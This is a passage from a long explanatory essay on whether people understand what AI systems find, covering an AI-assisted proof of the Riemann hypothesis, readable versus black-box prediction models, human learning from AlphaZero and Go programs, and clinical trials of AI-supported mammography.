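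One of its main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. This is useful because the two conditions together can force an object to be zero. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Similarly, a polynomial in Stepanov's method must be zero everywhere if it has more zeros than its degree allows.

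On December 2 Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that explains another part of the proof and that a specialist can follow in an afternoon. She samples a weighted sum over certain primes only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz shows that if an average of these samples grows no faster than roughly the square of the range it covers, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because any zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing upward too far to stay below that limit.

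But Holtz does not prove that the average stays below the limit. She relies on the Lean proof and its long chain of theta lifts for that. MeteoWeb adds that she wrote the note with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The note explains a result that an Anthropic model had helped discover.

Siniša Slijepčević and his colleagues at the University of Zagreb worked on the chain itself. He told srednja.hr in an interview, *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement, but they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. Below that was the construction he calls the theta tower. Several dozen AI agents spent four days untangling it, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost. The team wrote an account of the whole proof and found that some key steps use results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko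 Tadić and Goran Muić, who aren't named in the code.

Two other written versions have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz cautions that AI did much of the writing and that nobody has independently reviewed either version in full. Slijepčević thinks a professional mathematician could now check the entire proof, though it would probably take several years. So by early December people had a good outline and could look up any detail, but they had not understood the hardest part.

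If the theta tower turns out to be unavoidable, this case will still give premise 2 some support. Slijepčević doesn't expect that. He believes a short, elegant proof exists and hopes to find it by using ideas from the Lean proof to fill gaps in older, more elegant attempts. On November 29 the organization Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Lean proof's method to zeta functions for some larger number systems. The formal version compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and according to Root.cz someone still has to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems.

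It is also uncertain whether only a machine could have found a proof. Alpöge chose the approach. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who used no AI, became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof and takes a completely different route. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, calls the draft credible and sees no major gaps. But Masullo says it isn't fit to submit, and his earlier attempt failed. If the draft is correct, Masullo will also have proved the hypothesis, after almost 12 years of work.

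### Simplifying an AI's proof by hand

On October 6 OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis says that, for some number below 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part above that number. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who proved it would instantly win the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. She adds that some papers in the release later needed correction or withdrawal, which shows that an AI's argument can be wrong even if the AI has solved harder problems.

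Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University described the quasi-Riemann papers as horribly written. A few weeks later, he said he had condensed the argument from 49 pages to half a page, Superinteressante reports. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the length of OpenAI's paper as 199 pages, perhaps because OpenAI wrote two manuscripts. Half a page for specialists must leave out a lot, but by either count, an expert had found a central idea far shorter than the text around it.

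Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that much of the quasi-Riemann proof combines ideas people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He is more cautious about the full Riemann hypothesis, where the ingredients looked completely different to him at first glance. So the half-page summary is encouraging, but it may not be possible to condense Alpöge's proof as much.

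Something similar happened in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers had long assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model proved them wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies and strengthens that proof and gives an exponent of 1.9992. The new method has no practical use, since even if its steps took no longer than the old ones, it would halve the work only for lists of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

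Alman and Vassilevska Williams's work is better evidence of understanding than the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof. A program can shorten a proof by trial and error, as long as a checker catches its mistakes, but people strengthening one by hand have to see which steps can be improved and why. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the result well enough to adapt it in the same paper that made it public.

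### What mathematicians want from a proof

Conrad told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish a proof he only partly understood. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal thinks Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Authors normally write such an account because they know which steps matter and which are routine. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and says that a machine-generated proof can be entirely correct and still lack it.

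Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, although he too tells his students that understanding is the goal. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote.

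Litt's library is a search space, and the image shows why one can find a proof without understanding it. Finding one is harder than the image suggests, because almost every book in such a library is nonsense. Alpöge knew enough to direct Claude to a promising part of it.

Maynard is disappointed more by the result than by Alpöge's conduct. Almost everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so learning that it was certainly true added little. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. He thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is a clever combination of existing techniques.

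Events since the release mostly support Calegari. If Alpöge had waited until he could explain everything, Rubinstein, Holtz and the team in Zagreb could not have begun the work that made much of the proof intelligible within two weeks. Conrad still has a point about who does the work, because Alpöge got the credit for the theorem and left much of the explaining to others. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, will not recognize one until it has appeared in a suitable publication, withstood at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance among mathematicians.

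Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. Superinteressante reports his view that AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three on their own. AI has already helped with explaining, for example with the guides to the Riemann proof, but nobody has read the 1,687-page explanation, so it hasn't yet helped anyone understand.

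Computer scientists have begun to test directly whether authors understand their papers. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The committee still lets authors and reviewers use AI. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as usual.

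A video is weak evidence, since an author can rehearse an AI-written explanation, but questions are harder to prepare for. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

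## Experiments on readable models and on teaching people what machines found

Mathematicians can wait for someone to shorten an unreadable proof because a checker has already confirmed that it is correct. Nobody can prove that a trained model's predictions about the next patient or loan applicant will be correct, so it matters more whether a readable model would predict as well as a black box. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of datasets.

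### Three rules and a secret formula

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). She objects to training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that a readable model often predicts as well as a black box when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, so people making serious decisions should use a readable model from the start.

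Her main example is COMPAS, a score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a complete model that a program called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
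- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each rule. It took under a minute to find this list and prove that no other does better by that measure. Rudin reports that on the Broward County data, the rule list and COMPAS are about equally accurate and make both kinds of error at similar rates.

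Neither is very accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time for some 7,000 defendants from the county. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right about 55% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions reached about 67%, as did the pooled guesses of people recruited online, who had read a short description of each defendant.

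A short list of rules also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of records that hold only age, sex and prior offenses.

But COMPAS is a black box because its formula is secret, not because it is complex. Experts designed the formula by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if the company released it. The comparison shows that courts didn't need a secret score, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs a complicated one. Her more relevant finding is that standard machine-learning methods predict re-arrest no better than readable models do.

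Rudin objects that explanations can mislead even when they fit. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model, with race as one of its inputs, that reproduced COMPAS scores fairly well, and they accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, and if COMPAS combines them in a way that a simple formula can't capture, race will appear to matter. She has a similar complaint about heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In one example, a picture's map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks almost the same as its map of the evidence for a flute.

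Much of her evidence on accuracy comes from her own projects. In New York City, she helped the power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. But engineers who could read the models noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting these mistakes improved the predictions significantly.

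By 2018 Rudin had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This isn't strong evidence on its own, because a researcher who specializes in readable models may mostly see problems that suit those models. She also suggested requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would provide better evidence.

### The asthma rule

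In the mid-1990s, a group of US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was clearly the most accurate. About 86% of the time, it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, which statisticians call an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, which adds up a fixed number of points for each symptom or measurement, had an AUC of about 0.77.

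Another program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home without the care that was keeping them alive. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and might have learned others that nobody had noticed, so the researchers decided that the network was too dangerous to use on patients.

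Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which used an *additive model*. This model has a separate graph for each variable, such as one of risk against age, and a few more for pairs of variables. To score a patient, it adds up the patient's values from all the graphs. On the records of about 14,000 patients, its AUC was about 0.86, compared with about 0.85 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is too large to read. The additive model's graphs showed the asthma effect, and a doctor could remove it by editing one of them.

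Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care in the same hospitals. The asthma rule would have improved the model's score. Using the model would have caused the distribution shift, because its predictions would have changed who got treated. This is a strong argument for readable models, although someone still had to know enough medicine to see what was wrong with the rule.

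### Why there is often a simple model

In Caruana's case, a readable model happened to match the black box. Rudin and her colleagues have a theory of when to expect this. It starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four people give incompatible accounts of one crime.

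Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn the observation into a definition. Let L(*f*) be the error of a model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the best model in some large class. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class for which

L(*f*) ≤ L(*f*\*) + θ,

where θ is the amount of extra error people are willing to accept. If the best model is wrong on 28% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 29%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

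A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that every complicated model in the class has a simple model within some small distance of it, where distance measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of that radius, meaning a good model and all the models within that distance of it. The ball then contains a simple model, which is almost as accurate as the best model because it is in the Rashomon set. If the set contains ten such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

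The size of the set of models that predict about equally well is hard to measure for a realistic class of models, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a simple test. An analyst runs several very different algorithms on the data. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a readable model.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, apply the test to data that FICO, a US credit-scoring company, released for a competition. The task was to predict who would fail to repay a loan. The organizers thought no readable model would be accurate, so they asked for explanations of black boxes. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, were right between 70% and 74% of the time, and the most accurate was a readable one. A decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups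 was right about 72% of the time, and a program found it in eight seconds.

These models relied on different variables. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk increased the boosted trees' error by 18% but logistic regression's by only 2%. So people who read one good model can learn how it makes its predictions, but not why borrowers fail to pay or how some other model works.

According to the theory, noise produces large Rashomon sets. Noise here means outcomes that the available data don't determine. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces how this leads analysts to simpler models. Suppose that even a perfect model could predict only 75% of outcomes. In a test on 1,000 people, chance alone would typically move its score up or down by about 1.4 percentage points, so many slightly different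 models would look equally good. A complicated model also tends to learn chance patterns in the training data that don't recur. Analysts notice this when they test the model on new cases and switch to a simpler kind.

This reasoning fails when there is little noise, because a more complicated model may then get almost everything right and few others will match it. It also fails when no simple model comes close to the good complicated ones. A mathematically simple model may still be unreadable, like a weighted sum of 5,000 gene measurements. Even where a readable model exists, finding it can be very hard, which is one reason people settle for black boxes.

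### Comparisons on tables of data

The Rashomon argument suggests that readable models should do well on *tabular data*, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a meaningful quantity. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 such datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability (*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, 2026). Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but only with each other (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026). Additive models and programs that search for a short formula were usually best at predicting a quantity, but no method was reliably ahead at choosing between two categories.

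A fair comparison also needs the strongest available black boxes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark they keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets used by other researchers and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables whose columns revealed the answer. Each method gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, based on how often it beats the others. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times out of eleven.

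By the autumn of 2026 the benchmark covered 99 methods. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking, including these five:

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted decision trees | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | readable additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
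| Random forest, default settings | combined decision trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | readable weighted sum | 949 | 34.6% |

The explainable boosting machine is a version of the additive model that Caruana's team used on the pneumonia data. The error gap is the more useful column, because a method can win often but only by tiny margins. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines the gap as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over the datasets. For example, if the best method on a dataset has an AUC of 0.90, which counts as an error of 0.10, a method with CatBoost's average gap would have an AUC of about 0.880, and one with the additive model's gap would have about 0.873.

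The readable model gives up very little against the kinds of black box that were standard in 2025. CatBoost would beat it on about 72% of datasets, but usually not by much. With the same tuning, no method from the benchmark's original line-up is now rated more than 186 points above it. The additive model is also far better than the linear one, so a researcher who treats linear models as the only readable option will find a trade-off that comes mostly from that choice. *XNNTab* (2025) gives an extreme example from one of its seven datasets. Logistic regression scored 0.36 out of 1 and boosted trees scored 0.97, but an ordinary decision tree, which people can also read, scored 0.93.

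The new leaders are much further ahead of the additive model. Kumo-Tabular leads it by 737 points, which corresponds to odds of about 70 to 1 in its favor, and its error is very roughly a fifth lower. Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a large neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables. Given a new table, it predicts the missing answers directly from the labeled rows. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes how little anyone understands about what such networks do internally.

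This is a problem for the strongest form of Rudin's argument. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she writes that complex neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". That no longer looks right as a claim about tables in general, but some of the 51 datasets are surely noisier than others, and her claim may still hold for the noisiest. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested ten methods on health-survey data, with more than 88,000 people in the test group. The additive model scored 0.8430 and a foundation model scored 0.8440, a difference too small to matter. The foundation model needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

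TabArena also leaves out data for which a random split into training and test cases would be unrealistic, such as records in which the future differs from the past. It therefore measures accuracy with little distribution shift, and the asthma rule would have passed that kind of test. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such data, but its classification ranking of 41 methods has no explainable boosting machine.

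Readable models may yet become as accurate as black-box ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases, and the user can see which cases counted most. On 55 datasets, the modified model was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 83.33% for the best version of the unmodified model. But a neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so only the last step is readable.

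### Photographs, sentences and proteins

On images, no readable model is nearly as accurate as the best neural networks. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a linear model that works directly on the pixels is right about 40% of the time, while the best neural networks are right more than 99% of the time. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and moving a cat slightly to the left changes many of them, so a graph of one pixel's effect would not help anyone. There is also hardly any noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in vision and language and gives this lack of noise as the reason.

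She thinks image models can still be made partly readable. She and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of birds in their training images, and these networks come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. The user can see which wing the model matched to which, but not why it rated the two as similar.

For language, the natural readable model is a table of how often each word has followed the few words before it. On a standard set of newspaper text, the predictions of a good model of this type were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 141 equally likely words. GPT-3, a neural network from 2020, reduced that number to about 20, and language models have improved a lot since.

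Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, which biologists need to know to understand what the proteins do. By 2020, scientists had spent half a century trying to predict these shapes from physical principles. Every two years, research groups compete to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of a laboratory measurement. In the organizers' overall ranking, it had 244 points and the runner-up had 91.

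These three fields give premise 2 its best support so far, because so many capable people have looked for alternatives for so long. They are also close to what Holm had in mind when she said some problems would have no interpretable alternative. But people can often check individual answers even though they can't follow the model. A biologist can measure a protein's shape when the prediction matters, and anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it shows a cat.

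### Teaching grandmasters

When nobody can replace a black box with a readable model, people may still be able to learn what it has found. Chess is a convenient test because machines play far better than people and experts have studied the game for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that its network nevertheless contains many concepts that human players use.

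Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that human players don't use. AlphaZero's network converts each position into thousands of numbers, and the program also looks ahead through possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero liked best in a position and compared it with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network, that gave every position in the preferred line at least as high a total as the corresponding position in the rejected lines. If *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's numbers after *t* moves of the two lines, the weights *v* must satisfy

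*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

Of all the sets of weights that do this, the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. Each such set is a candidate for a concept, something that AlphaZero chose moves to increase. The researchers looked for difficult ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

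The researchers tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. They showed it examples of the concept and then gave it new positions to solve. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27% of the rest because patterns from human games described those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did.

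Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next saw AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
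|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a sensible square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further, to attack, and retreated to that square only after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, provoked a pawn move that weakened the position of Black's king. As a result, several moves later White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed where it was.

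Schut and colleagues tested only four players and call the result a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A control group could have tested this. When the student was a computer program, lessons on a concept worked much better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, perhaps because few world champions are available to recruit.

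It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. They got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments show that they could follow particular plans. But the researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture it. A player who can recognize such positions but cannot say what defines them has learned a skill without fully understanding the concept.

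### Go before and after AlphaGo

Evidence from the game of Go covers far more people, although it didn't come from an experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have made. The study rated a decision as better when the difference between the two estimates was smaller.

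Shin and colleagues found that the quality of Go players' decisions had barely changed for decades but rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves now tended to be better than familiar ones.

According to Scientific American, the researchers found that memorizing the programs' most common openings could not fully account for the players' improvement.

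An observational study like this can show that human play changed and when. The timing makes a coincidence unlikely, because no comparable jump had occurred in the previous 66 years. But every professional lived through the change at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access to AI. The study therefore can't separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the training programs that followed, or from anything else that changed in professional Go around 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* concludes that AI "may have improved" human decisions, which is suitably cautious.

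The scoring also has a weakness, because a Go program judged the moves and players who imitated such programs would score better by definition. This matters less in Go than it might in another field, since these programs beat every human and their evaluations of moves are the best available. But a player can copy good moves without knowing why they are good, and a record of moves can't show whether the player understood them.

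### Catching a model's mistakes

Experiments have mostly given little support to the hope that a readable model, or an explanation of an unreadable one, will help people notice when the model is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with just two variables understood the model better, in the sense that they could više accurately predict its output, but they made no better use of its predictions. For unusual apartments, where the model was badly wrong, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from noticing what was odd about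 the apartment. This result is awkward for Rudin, because the participants had the kind of model she recommends. However, they were not real-estate experts, and they had no chance to improve the model or its data, where she saw the largest benefits.

Explanations of black boxes have done no better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

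Doctors are vulnerable to this too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians judged the causes correctly 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, or by about 4 when it came with a heat map of the X-ray. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11 points. When heat maps showed that a biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the difference between 9 and 11 could easily be due to chance.

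*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

Fluent explanations from language models raise the same problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people check factual claims with either a language model's explanation or a set of search results. People were faster with the explanations and similarly accurate overall, but they tended to believe an explanation even when it was wrong.

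*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) is an encouraging exception. Participants solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. With explanations, they accepted bad advice just as often in easy mazes but less often in hard ones, where a good explanation let them check the answer with much less effort than solving the maze themselves. The effort of checking may also explain why the heat maps did so little for the doctors, who still had to read the whole X-ray to find out whether the model was right.

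## The record of unexplained systems in medicine, driving and weather forecasting

If explanations seldom help people catch a model's mistakes, anyone who relies on a black box needs another reason to trust it. Doctors have long used drugs whose effects they could observe but not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. The psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and researchers still aren't sure why. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, so doctors measure its level in the patient's blood, which they can do without knowing what it does in the brain.

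### Benefit before explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, a colleague of Holm's at Carnegie Mellon, used such cases to defend black boxes in medicine. He argued that engineers can explain a bridge because they know almost everything that affects whether it stands. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and evidence that a treatment works is often more secure than the theory behind it. Surgeons used to remove far more than the tumor from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying sooner.

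London also pointed out that a doctor's judgment is often opaque, even to other doctors. He concluded that patients will die if hospitals choose a readable model over a more accurate black box just because it is readable, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

Aspirin's later history only partly supports him. Vane's discovery explained why the drug irritates the stomach as well as relieving pain, and chemists used this knowledge to design painkillers that would spare the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, did cause fewer stomach problems, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Understanding how aspirin worked helped chemists design Vioxx, but they still needed a trial to find out whether it was safe.

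A randomized trial can test a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows. Researchers assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison group by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including causes of disease that nobody has thought of. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely reason. Like Lean checking a proof, a trial can check a treatment no matter how anyone found it. But a proof checked in Lean covers every case of a theorem, while a trial gives an average for the kind of patient who took part. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000.

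London applied the same reasoning to the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested on. This is sensible, but the researchers discovered the problem only because another model had produced a readable rule about asthma.

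London's critics argue that a less accurate model might save more lives if people can understand it, because a prediction helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly and the patient accepts it. This is possible, and a trial can test it by measuring how doctors perform with the model rather than how the model performs alone.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI did this for mammography, one of Holm's two examples of black boxes with high stakes. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening program. In the trial's AI group, a program called Transpara first estimated the risk of cancer from the images. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography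 screening*, report the final results for women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
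| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers on the mammogram, while others grew later. The AI group had 12% fewer, but this could easily be luck. Chance alone typically makes two counts of around 90 differ by about 13, and these differ by 11. The researchers had set out to show only that AI support wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%. They succeeded, because their results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

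Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 29% increase in cancers found at screening and 44% less reading for radiologists. The increase is much too large to be a fluke, but early detection is useful only if it changes what happens to the patient. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group over the whole period. Many of these would presumably have come to light later anyway. Some may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused trouble, and finding those exposes women to treatment they don't need. The trial can't yet show how many were of each kind, and it has no results on deaths.

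The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one AI system on one type of machine, in one country and with mostly experienced radiologists, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* noted that in early 2026 MASAI was still the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results. More are under way. Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, lists a Norwegian trial with 140,000 women and an American one with 400,000, both using Transpara. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a three-year trial in November 2026 that will include nearly 700,000 women.

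In a German study of more than 460,000 women, radiologists who used a different AI system found 17.6% more cancers than those who didn't. The women weren't randomly assigned to groups, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's, but it suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one AI system or one country.

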